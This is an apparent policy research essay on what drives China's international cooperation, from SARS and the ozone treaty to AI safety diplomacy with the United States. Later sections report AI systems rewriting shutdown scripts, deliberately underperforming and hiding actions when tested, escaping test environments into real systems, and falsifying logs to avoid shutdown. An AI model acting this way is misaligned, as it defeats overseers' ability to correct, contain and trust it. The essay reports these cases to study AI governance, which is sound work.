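If the penalty for concealment is half the original blame, hiding is the better choice whenever the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. If the penalty is twice the original blame, hiding is better only when that chance is below one-third.

A worse outbreak can make concealment more or less tempting. More patients make exposure more likely, but a larger disaster also brings more blame for admitting it, which increases the temptation to hide it if F stays the same. After SARS, China's leaders made exposure more likely by letting hospitals report directly, and raised the penalty for concealment by dismissing officials. They did much less to protect people who reported bad news early. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang for his warnings, and the government called him a hero only after his death.

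The same reasoning applies to Beijing's dealings with other countries. The WHO estimates that COVID-19 killed 20 million people, so the blame for causing it would be immense. Most of the missing evidence is in Wuhan, where foreigners cannot collect it without permission. This reasoning leaves out what a country gains from early help, and it assumes that officials think ahead, which frightened people often don't. But it explains why outside detection matters so much in the ozone case.

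### Ozone

The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and insulating foam, destroy it. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but China did not join.

Zhao and Ortolano interviewed officials for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* and found that Chinese ministries disagreed about the Montreal Protocol. The chemical industry ministry feared that newly built factories would close. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs. The light industry ministry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the protocol banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members.

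The ministries decided that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help for developing countries. In 1989 Chinese delegates proposed an international fund, and China lobbied for it together with India. Both countries had leverage because their production could grow quickly enough to undo the cuts made elsewhere. The 1990 London amendments created the fund, and China joined in June 1991. By the end of 2025 the fund had approved $1.58 billion for China, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

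Damage at home had little to do with this decision. A Peking University scientist, Tang Xiaoyan, had studied ozone loss since 1984 and helped persuade leaders that it mattered, but the ministries argued about factories, exports and aid. Zhao and Ortolano call the fund the dominant incentive. The order of events supports them, because the 1987 text already included the trade ban and China still had not joined. China stayed out until it had won concessions, which is much what Kastner and colleagues would expect of a rising power whose support others need.

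The fund's money was not always enough to win China's agreement. China put off joining a 1992 amendment on methyl bromide, a pesticide, until 2003 because its agriculture ministry and tobacco monopoly worried about farmers. It lost further aid for testing alternatives because of its refusal to join.

Later, China accepted limits on another group of chemicals before it had to. These were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the earlier chemicals but warm the climate. China opposed limits from 2009, changed its position in 2013 after talks with the United States, and in 2016 accepted an earlier timetable than India did under the Kigali Amendment. *Growing Apart* (Yang, 2023) attributes the difference mainly to trade. Chinese manufacturers exported much of their output and had begun adapting as soon as other countries proposed limits, whereas Indian companies sold mostly at home. China's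 political system also allowed the government to go further than industry wanted.

### CFC-11 and detection from abroad

China had officially stopped producing CFCs by 2010. In May 2018, scientists reported in *Nature* that the atmospheric concentration of one of them, CFC-11, was falling much more slowly than expected. They suspected new production, probably in East Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then bought samples through online sellers in China and accused 18 foam companies of using CFC-11 illegally.

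Yang, who watched the Chinese delegation respond at a treaty meeting that July, reports in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (2024) that it denounced the EIA's report as "baseless accusations" but praised the *Nature* article and promised to cooperate. Other governments were worried, and Japan said it might become difficult to keep financing the fund at its current level if countries receiving the money were still producing CFCs.

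Between August and October, Chinese inspectors visited 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in products from ten of them and discovered two illegal production sites. In November China admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak". It later set up a hotline for whistleblowers, raised penalties and invited the EIA to Beijing to discuss enforcement.

Measurements made outside China show that its CFC-11 emissions fell. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma sample polluted air arriving from the mainland, and scientists use wind data to trace where it came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* traced the earlier rise mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the US atmospheric agency NOAA, puts emissions from eastern China at about 7,200 tonnes a year in 2008–2012,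 15,000 in 2014–2017 and 5,000 in 2019.

It is less certain that the inspections caused the fall. The two sites accounted for only 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, a tiny fraction of the extra emissions, so most producers either stopped before inspectors arrived or went undetected. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, also found that emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 fell one to two years before those of CFC-11 itself, so production may have started to decline before the scandal became public. Park and colleagues say only that timely reporting and action by China's industry and government "perhaps" prevented a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

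Still, China went from denunciation to admission in four months, even though the subject had caused no outcry at home. Foreigners had independent measurements, the likely culprits were small companies, and stopping them cost the country very little. Admitting the problem also let Beijing present itself as the enforcer.

Monitoring has continued to raise doubts about compliance. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFCs. This does not prove a violation, because the treaty lets factories use the chemical to make others. Eastern China's emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and industrial by-product, fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023. But the title of *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* indicates that global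 emissions have not fallen as far as governments' promises imply.

### Mercury

Mercury resembles the climate case more closely because much of it comes from burning coal. It builds up in fish and damages human health. In the mid-2000s China and India, the two largest emitters, opposed a binding treaty. They questioned whether action was necessary and said removing mercury from smokestacks was not feasible. The United States also opposed a treaty until President Obama took office in 2009.

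China and India remained allies for most of the later negotiations. At one session a Chinese negotiator called his Indian counterpart his "brother", and at the fourth of five sessions the two countries jointly opposed mandatory emission cuts. At the last session, in January 2013, China suddenly accepted mandatory controls on new sources and timelines for existing ones. It signed the treaty, the Minamata Convention, later that year and offered money to help other countries carry it out. India did not sign until late 2014.

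*Splitting the South* (Stokes, Giang and Selin, 2016) attributes the break to three differences between the countries. Air pollution had become a political problem in China, which had responded with strict rules for power stations. Equipment that removes soot and sulphur also captures some mercury, and the share of Chinese coal plants with sulphur controls had risen from 14 to 86 percent over ten years. China had also set its own mercury limit in 2011, based on German values. Experts interviewed for the paper were confident that most plants would meet it without mercury-specific equipment.

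The second difference was development. China had nearly finished bringing electricity to its population, while a quarter of Indians had no electricity, and India planned many more coal plants to supply them. The third difference was scientific knowledge. Four of the 18 members of China's delegation at the last session were academic scientists, while India's delegation had none. Chinese researchers had documented contaminated sites and people exposed to mercury through rice. They had also shown that China was the largest source of the mercury falling on its own territory, so cutting emissions would benefit China first.

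Years of worsening air had led China to adopt power-station rules in 2011, which made the mercury treaty cheap to comply with. Chinese negotiators also kept the cost down by helping to limit the treaty to major sources and to controls rather than fixed reductions. Beijing's notorious smog came in the same month as the final negotiating session, so it cannot have been the main cause of rules adopted in 2011.

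India shows that harm alone would not have been enough to change China's position. India's air was also dangerous, but its public and regulators gave priority to food, poverty and basic services. Stokes and colleagues relied heavily on interviews with foreign negotiators, so they are better able to explain why China could change its position than to show who in Beijing made the decision.

### Nuclear weapons

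China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 and long condemned the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way for the superpowers to preserve their monopoly. It joined the treaty in March 1992. In September 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, less than two months after its own last test. Neither step followed any visible disaster in China.

Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty required China to give up fairly little, because the treaty recognises it as one of five states that may have nuclear weapons. Joining was also useful because China wanted to end its isolation after Western governments imposed sanctions in response to the army's crushing of the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. When France announced in 1991 that it would join, China was about to be the only one of the five outside the treaty.

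The test ban was a greater sacrifice. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so a ban would preserve the American advantage in knowledge of warhead design.

Two books explain China's growing restraint differently. Evan Medeiros, in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), attributes much of it to American pressure and rewards. In 1996, for instance, the United States threatened sanctions over Chinese sales of nuclear equipment to Pakistan, and China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that international inspectors could not visit. The next year China agreed to end new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and in return the United States cleared the way for American companies to sell reactors to China.

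Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Social States* (2008), stresses socialisation, in which a government's representatives adopt the habits and standards of a group they have joined. They may copy its procedures, come to believe its arguments, or want its approval. He attributes China's signing of the test ban treaty mainly to the wish for approval. Nobody paid China to sign or threatened it with serious sanctions, but most developing countries wanted the treaty, and China did not want to be the state that wrecked it.

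These explanations fit different commitments. China's promises about particular exports closely followed American threats and offers, but its signing of the test ban did not. Contact with foreign specialists also helped create a community of arms-control experts in Beijing who could explain the consequences of refusing to their superiors. Still, Lyu (2019) observed in *Three Lessons China Has Learned About Global Governance* that China had struggled to fit into political and military arrangements but had benefited greatly from economic ones. China, like the United States, has signed the test ban but never ratified it.

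### Commercial cyber theft

In the early 2010s, American companies complained that hackers working for the Chinese state were stealing their designs and business plans. Beijing denied it and described China as a victim of hacking. The damage was in the United States, and Chinese companies stood to gain from the theft.

The United States increased pressure on China over cyber theft in stages. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese military officers. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions against people and companies that profited from cyber theft. In August, weeks before Xi's first state visit to the United States, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use them. China quickly sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual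 property to help its companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments, which both countries wanted to continue.

The threat of sanctions best explains the timing. The promise also applied equally to both countries, so Xi could agree to it without admitting anything.

The agreement's effect on theft is harder to establish. FireEye, an American cybersecurity company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was then reorganising the armed forces and suppressing corruption, which probably left officers less free to hack for private clients. The indictments may also have helped. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so some hackers may have become more careful rather than stopped.

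China's restraint did not last. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was no longer keeping to the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries. By then the United States had imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods for other reasons, so China had less to gain from keeping the agreement. On this evidence, the agreement held for two or three years at most, and some of the improvement would have happened without it.

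### Comparing the cases

The judgements in this table are approximate, particularly those about cost.

| Case | Visible harm in China? | Who could be blamed? | Cost of compliance | Money or pressure | Could others verify? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 2013–2015 | Yes, through smog | Many polluters; rich countries for past emissions | High overall, lower where it also cleaned the air | US diplomacy | Partly | Pledges at Paris |
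| HIV/AIDS | Yes | Foreigners, in the usual account; officials in Henan | Low | Large foreign aid | Partly | Cooperation under state control |
| SARS | Yes | Chinese officials | Moderate | WHO travel warnings, foreign press | Yes, once it spread | Secrecy, then opening |
| COVID-19 origins | Yes, severe | China | Very high, in blame | US accusations | No, without Chinese data | Data withheld |
| Joining the ozone treaty | Little | Mainly rich countries | Moderate | Aid fund, trade ban | Partly | Joined in 1991 |
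| CFC-11 | Little | Small companies, weak regulators | Low | Foreign scrutiny | Yes, from air samples | Denial, then crackdown |
| Mercury | Yes, mostly through dirty air | Many polluters | Low by 2013 | Little | Partly | Binding controls |
| Nuclear treaties | No | Nobody in particular | Low for non-proliferation, higher for the test ban | US pressure, wish for approval | Yes, for most tests | Joined one, signed the other |
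| Cyber theft | No | State hackers | Moderate | Threat of sanctions | Partly | Promise that lapsed |

Harm at home was neither necessary nor sufficient for China to cooperate. It joined the ozone treaty for money and market access, signed the nuclear test ban largely for its reputation, and made its promise on cyber theft under threat. COVID-19 did more damage than SARS, but China was less open about its source.

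Harm contributed to China's cooperation on AIDS, mercury and climate change, and on SARS after April 2003. In each case China already wanted, for its own sake, much of what other countries were asking for, such as treatment for patients, cleaner power stations or an end to an epidemic. Blame was also widely shared, lay abroad or could no longer be avoided. Foreign money or pressure helped in most cases, but seems to have mattered least for mercury, where domestic rules had already brought about most of the change.

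China responded to harm with secrecy when disclosure would have identified Chinese officials or institutions as responsible and they controlled the evidence. Both conditions held during the first months of SARS and still hold for the origins of COVID-19. But foreigners could measure CFC-11 emissions themselves, and China's denial lasted only a few months.

The government relied on domestic measures alone when these could remove the harm people saw. It could lock down a city or fit filters to a coal plant without other countries' help, and neither required it to share data or limit its carbon emissions.

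These patterns rest on a few cases, and scholars tend to study those in which China changed its position. Including problems that hurt China but never led to negotiation might make domestic harm look like an even weaker explanation. The commitments also differed in how long they lasted. China has complied longest on ozone, with an interruption that outsiders detected, and in that case both payments and monitoring continued for decades. The cyber promise depended mostly on a threat made before one state visit and lapsed within about three years.

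## Which AI harms has China felt at home, and have they moved its diplomacy?

Damage inside China helped change its diplomacy on climate, mercury and AIDS. With AI, the harm and the diplomacy are both still developing. Chinese authorities already treat several harms as real: fraud and deepfakes, harm to children, insecure AI agents, lost jobs and more powerful cyberattacks. They have responded to all of them at home, with binding rules for some and only warnings for others. An effect on foreign policy is harder to find, because China called for human control of AI before most of these harms appeared.

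### The harms and the rules that followed

Chinese regulators acted early on deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people's faces or voices. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast transcript from May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes the deepfake rules as part of a series from 2021 to 2023 that began with recommendation algorithms and ended with generative AI. He thinks the whole series was meant to control information.

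Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, still put politics first when he listed six AI risks in a government magazine in September 2026. He warned that hostile forces were using deepfakes, AI-generated text and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours cheaply, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. Scholars also mention ordinary crime. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University included AI-enabled fraud in a list of high-risk subjects for China and the United States to discuss, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

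Harm to children led to a much more specific rule. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions (chatbots that maintain an emotional relationship with the user). It took effect on 15 July. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or virtual relatives. They must provide separate modes for different age groups and obtain a parent's consent for users under 14. Sheehan links the regulation to worries about addiction, effects on minors and psychosis.

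The agencies also weakened parts of their draft, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The draft had required a person to take over the conversation in dangerous situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final text calls only for "necessary intervention measures" and for contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies also exempted tutoring bots and office assistants, and added childcare to the uses they encourage. They avoided requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale, even when children were at risk.

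AI agents became a domestic security problem early in 2026, when an autonomous agent called OpenClaw drew a surge of attention and Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, then published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems.

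In May the CAC, the economic planning body and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, founder of the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first.

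Job losses have led to warnings in TC260's non-binding framework, but not to a rule like the one on AI companions. Local leaders have a reason to care about job losses, because their superiors assess them partly on job creation and social stability. But they are also accountable for innovation and business growth, which AI is supposed to increase. Sheehan expects the effects on labour to receive more attention in the next stage of regulation.

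China has so far responded to cyberattacks mainly with testing and defence. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, tested AI coding models and found weak safeguards against their use in hacking, AI Safety in China reported. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 did not directly address such misuse. The authorities have since run national trials of whether AI can find software flaws, detect attacks and spot suspicious agents. According to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, 251 teams from 151 organisations took part.

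### Control, harness, govern

Sheehan sums up China's approach to a new technology as "control, harness, govern". The government first secures political control over what people can say and see with the technology. Once the government feels safe, it encourages businesses to use the technology throughout the economy. It then addresses social effects that do not directly threaten the Party.

China's internet went through these stages over more than a decade. Sheehan moved to China in 2010 and remembers about two years of fairly wild activity online. A crackdown followed from roughly 2012 to 2014. Its targets included the "Big Vs", commentators with huge followings, and users could become legally liable for a post shared 500 times. Around 2014 or 2015, the government began to harness the internet through its Internet Plus campaign, and mobile services spread rapidly. Laws on cybersecurity and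 personal information came next, followed by action against monopolies and a wider campaign against technology companies.

For AI, Sheehan dates the control stage to 2021–2023. It hurt the industry, as companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 until the CAC's rules on generative AI took effect that August. The harnessing stage is the AI Plus programme, named after Internet Plus. Sheehan considers the April 2026 regulation on AI companions the start of the third stage.

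Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, extended the comparison in the same conversation. For years, internet companies could do much as they liked as long as they censored their users. Officials then saw that the sector also created financial and social risks, and cracked down on the whole sector at once. Gewirtz expects a similar reckoning for AI and thinks it has been slow to come partly because AI is an area of national competition.

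The stages overlap more than this suggests. In 2024, when AI Plus was only getting started, TC260 was already writing about AI that might compete with humans for control. All three stages are also domestic. A government can censor, promote and regulate a technology without help from abroad, so the sequence helps predict new Chinese regulations but is little help in predicting new diplomacy.

### Three versions of the safety framework

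After issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to issue more binding laws. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC has kept its influence through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee TC260 updates every September. The three versions are a yearly record of what worries the regulator and its advisers.

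| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour** | Vague remarks on changing social relations | Labour may lose value relative to capital | Effects on social structure among the "secondary" risks |
| **Misuse** | Brief | More prominent, especially abuse of open-source models | Automated cyberattacks become a main theme |
| **Self-improvement** | Future AI might copy itself | Intelligence might make a sudden "leap" | A "self-accelerating trend" has already appeared |
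| **Deception** | Not a main theme | Not a main theme | Reported cases of models deceiving testers |
| **Loss of control** | Future AI might compete with humans for control | A new principle of preventing loss of control | The same principle, with a focus on AI agents |

Specialists disagreed about how seriously the first version treated extreme risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China called it the country's first such framework to cover frontier risks substantially, while Sheehan found it very light on them. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Both assessments are fair, since no earlier Chinese framework had gone so far, but the scenario was brief and hypothetical.

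In the second version, TC260 added the "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a separate principle. A later commentary on the CAC's website linked that principle to threats to human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Sheehan also noticed a more serious treatment of jobs.

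The new wording did not mean officials had settled on a view. People involved in the second version told Sheehan, when he asked about its safety passages, that safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. CAICT, which also helps set AI standards, ranked loss of control over human-level AI as only a medium-to-low priority.

The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), differs most in its evidence. It describes models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working after users had told them to stop. Other models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of isolated test environments to improve their scores and entered real outside systems. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports. It also says people should watch whether AI's progress will outrun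 human foresight and control.

TC260 also expanded its treatment of misuse. It warns that attackers can now carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, that defences built on fixed rules may fail, and that an agent might begin an attack unprompted while pursuing a legitimate task. The committee notes that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot audit them.

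The practical advice is mostly about agents. TC260 recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that humans approve its high-risk actions, and that operators cancel its credentials when they retire it. The South Korean article *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, from OhmyNews, compares this to how an organisation hires, supervises and dismisses staff. There is also a five-level system for grading risks.

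The committee calls for research into common guidelines on catastrophic AI risks. But it still names innovation as its first priority, and it classifies foreign export controls as a safety risk alongside faulty chips and poisoned data. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC data centre, acknowledged that regular professional testing for contaminated data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards was still lacking, according to state media outlet CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

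### Mythos and the escaped agents

Many of the developments between the second and third versions happened outside China. In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic told governments and partners about Claude Mythos, a model that could find software flaws and quickly turn them into working attacks. Anthropic gave access only to its own researchers and a few trusted outsiders. Later that year AI agents from American companies escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Researchers told Reuters that the Chinese model Kimi K3 also bypassed a British government testing environment.

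Chinese accounts of Mythos began to appear in May. In an essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited it as an example of how quickly general-purpose AI was advancing. The think tank warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards a solution.

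Senior officials spoke more openly in September. Wang Lihong of the CAC urged particular vigilance against frontier models that get around safety limits and attack real systems. Chen Yixin wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had begun a new phase of cyber conflict, with flaw-finding on an industrial scale and "AI against AI". He considered such models a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure.

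Accounts conflict on how alarmed Beijing was in private. Sheehan heard different things from people who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy. Some officials played Mythos down as another cyber problem of the kind they had handled for years, while others seemed "pretty shook" and wanted to talk about it. He said in May that nobody outside yet knew how the Party had reacted to the news.

Visitors to the World AI Conference in July also came away with different impressions, as recorded in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Alvin Wang Graylin reported that regulators still cared mainly about information security and political content, and that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities. Paul Triolo saw a major change in Chinese thinking about safety since the previous year's conference. He based this largely on the growing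 network of institutions that test advanced models.

These accounts are easier to reconcile if some institutions were more alarmed than others. Triolo was describing safety specialists, while Graylin was describing laboratories and content regulators. Chen runs a security ministry, which is responsible for warning of foreign threats and may gain influence by doing so. The public statements show that parts of the security system took the cyber danger seriously by September. They are much weaker evidence that the leadership had come to fear AI escaping human control, because Chen's article is mainly about what hostile people and governments might do with AI.

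In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant in unofficial US–China talks described a similar gap. Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and future agents, while Chinese policymakers and industry figures were more concerned with chip restrictions, content rules, companion apps and copyright. Some Chinese participants asked why a country without a national AI law should lead the conversation on safety.

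### Did the harms come before the diplomacy?

China's general call to keep AI under human control came before the domestic harms, so they cannot have prompted it. China's ambassador asked for a "stop button" in July 2023, and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration that November, before OpenClaw or Mythos existed. AI Safety in China reported that a Politburo study session in February 2025, more than a year before the agent incidents, classified AI risks under public security, together with disaster prevention and workplace safety.

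China's regulations on deepfakes and AI companions developed largely independently of its diplomacy on AI safety. Millions of users could have noticed the harms from these technologies, and the authorities responded with detailed rules. But China's main international requests on safety concern human control, risk testing and early warning, and would be much the same without users' attachment to chatbots.

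AI agents better fit the claim that harms at home have moved China's diplomacy. Chinese authorities issued security warnings about OpenClaw early in 2026 and a national policy on agents in May. In July, at the World AI Conference, the CAC presented an initiative on governing agents internationally. But agents were also the theme of the conference, where speakers promoted them as a source of productivity, so China had a commercial reason to help write the rules. In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan pointed out that the initiative has a section on respecting different models of governance, which leaves each state free to regulate agents its own way.

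China took another diplomatic step after Mythos when it agreed in May 2026 to open an AI dialogue with the United States. Mythos is not known to have harmed anyone in China by then. Sheehan's impression, which he said was not based on inside information, was that Washington had pushed for the subject. China's agreement is therefore better evidence that it was willing to accept an American proposal than that events at home had changed its position.

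Xi's 17 July remarks on loss of control are also hard to attribute to the agent incidents. Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, disclosed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents soon after Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July, probably too late to influence the speech. The incidents more likely influenced the September statements by Wang and Chen and the new framework, whose examples closely resemble what happened.

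In the same months, Chinese models also became more capable and American officials became more interested in talking. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* attributes China's growing attention to risk to the speed of frontier development, while noting that critics expect Beijing to use talks mainly to complain about export controls. The dates therefore cannot separate the effect of harm from the effects of these other changes. They do show that China began to care about controlling AI before AI had hurt it.

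Problems with AI agents at home and accidents abroad seem to have made Chinese officials more specific about what could go wrong. They used to speak mainly of "controllability", and now refer to escaped test models and agents with too many permissions. But this has not yet led China to accept a burdensome international obligation.

### Which harms give China a reason to cooperate?

China can regulate AI companions without other countries' help, because the companies that serve Chinese children operate under Chinese law and a regulator in Beijing can order them to remove a virtual boyfriend. It can also deal with job losses on its own. China can make its own platforms take down deepfakes, though methods for detecting them and tracing their origin might be worth exchanging with other countries. Cai proposed such an exchange, but warned that China would not accept risk assessments "defined unilaterally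 by the US".

Fraud is partly an international problem because some of the criminals are abroad. Sheehan acknowledged that people who study South-East Asia's scam compounds might see the threat from foreign criminals very differently from most Chinese AI experts. China could pursue these criminals through ordinary police cooperation, which doesn't require an agreement on frontier AI.

Cyberattacks give a stronger reason to cooperate. China can repair its own networks, but it cannot control who obtains an American model, and the United States has the same problem with Chinese open models. The shared interest is limited because both governments also want to use AI against each other. Sheehan advised each side to assume that the other will do so in every possible way. The obvious common enemies are therefore criminals and terrorists.

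Sheehan and Gewirtz disagree about how much Beijing fears foreign groups using AI to build weapons. Sheehan tentatively suggested that China worries about this less than the United States does because it does not see itself as a main target of international terrorism. Gewirtz said that the Party under Xi plans for the worst case more than any other government he knows, and that it may have discounted the threat of AI-assisted weapons because it doubted what AI could do. If Gewirtz is right, a convincing test of a model's abilities could change Beijing's view without any attack, though such a test would have less effect if Sheehan is right.

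Loss of control is the clearest reason to cooperate. Many of the Americans in the unofficial talks argued that if the first serious accident happened in the United States, the consequences would soon reach China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. She recommended parallel exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents.

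Few people in China have felt any harm from loss of control, however. Parents can see a child's attachment to a chatbot and a bank can count its losses from fraud, but people hear about a model escaping from a foreign laboratory only through the news. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support in China, and that joint work against the misuse of AI in cyber, biological and chemical attacks had better prospects. The Chinese government therefore least needs foreign partners to deal with the AI harms that its people notice most.

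### Is it too late to wait for a disaster?

Beijing's smog lasted for years, which left time to close old boilers, but a catastrophic AI accident might leave no time to respond. The Americans in the unofficial talks made this argument for building warning systems and sharing information before an accident happens. If they are right, and the theory that China moves only after suffering visible damage is also accurate, China might act too late.

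The same argument exists in China. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, used the image of an "AI Chernobyl". Weng criticised existing research for treating AI like an ordinary social risk and paying too little attention to future effects. Weng proposed designing systems in advance with safety thresholds, worst-case plans and backups that tolerate failure.

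One reply is that incidents short of a disaster can also make governments act. The Geopolitechs essay compares Mythos to earlier shocks that did so, among them the Cuban Missile Crisis, a frightening near miss that helped lead to treaties on nuclear testing and proliferation. In the ozone case, China changed its behaviour because of measurements from abroad, even though the public had noticed no harm. The agent incidents of 2026 already appear in China's safety framework, although they happened mostly to foreigners.

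A warning can lead to joint action in time only if it comes before the disaster, governments respond to it together, and enough time remains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chances of these are 80%, 50% and 50%, each given the one before. The chance of joint action in time is then only 20%. If the two governments had already agreed how to report and investigate incidents, and this raised the chance of a joint response to 80%, the total would rise to 32%. So even when a warning is very likely, joint action in time can be unlikely, and preparation beforehand would still matter.

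The second condition is the most doubtful for China. Chen responded to Mythos by calling for stronger Chinese security, which is sensible but requires no agreement with other countries. An accident at an American company can also confirm the belief that the United States should regulate itself first. An accident with a Chinese model would be harder to dismiss, but officials might hide it, as they hid SARS.

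Laboratory tests can provide warnings before accidents happen, and Chinese researchers' tests are doing so. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some falsified logs to avoid what seemed to be an impending shutdown. Researchers at Fudan University found that weaker agents tended to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misconduct as legitimate behaviour. If that pattern continues, warnings will become harder to recognise as models improve.

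## How does rivalry with the United States limit what China will accept?

China and the United States could prepare together for a serious AI accident, but each suspects the other of ulterior motives. China has held official talks on AI with the United States under two American presidents. It has agreed to exchange views, open a channel for reporting incidents and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but none of these agreements restricts how Chinese companies build or release models.

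### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The Biden administration pressed China to put AI safety on the agenda when the two presidents met. Julian Gewirtz, who was then at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing was unreceptive at first. Chinese officials saw that competition in AI was intensifying, and they resented US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. In Gewirtz's account, they changed their minds when they realised that other countries expected the two strongest powers to lead, and that talking had little downside.

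Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, and the two governments authorised further talks.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. But according to Geopolitechs, the American agenda was mainly about the misuse of AI, including by China. If so, each delegation came partly to complain about the other, and the Chinese side looks less evasive. Some Americans also complained that China had sent diplomats and general policy officials who did not seriously discuss frontier risks. A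 few months later, the United States hosted a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem particularly interested. Gewirtz, who served in the Biden administration, says that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety. For most of the next year and a half, the two governments argued about chips instead.

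AI returned to the US-China agenda after Anthropic began briefing officials on its Mythos model. On 24 April 2026, a US Treasury official said that AI would be discussed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue there but did not formalise it. Scholars at Fudan University still thought the visit had helped move AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks.

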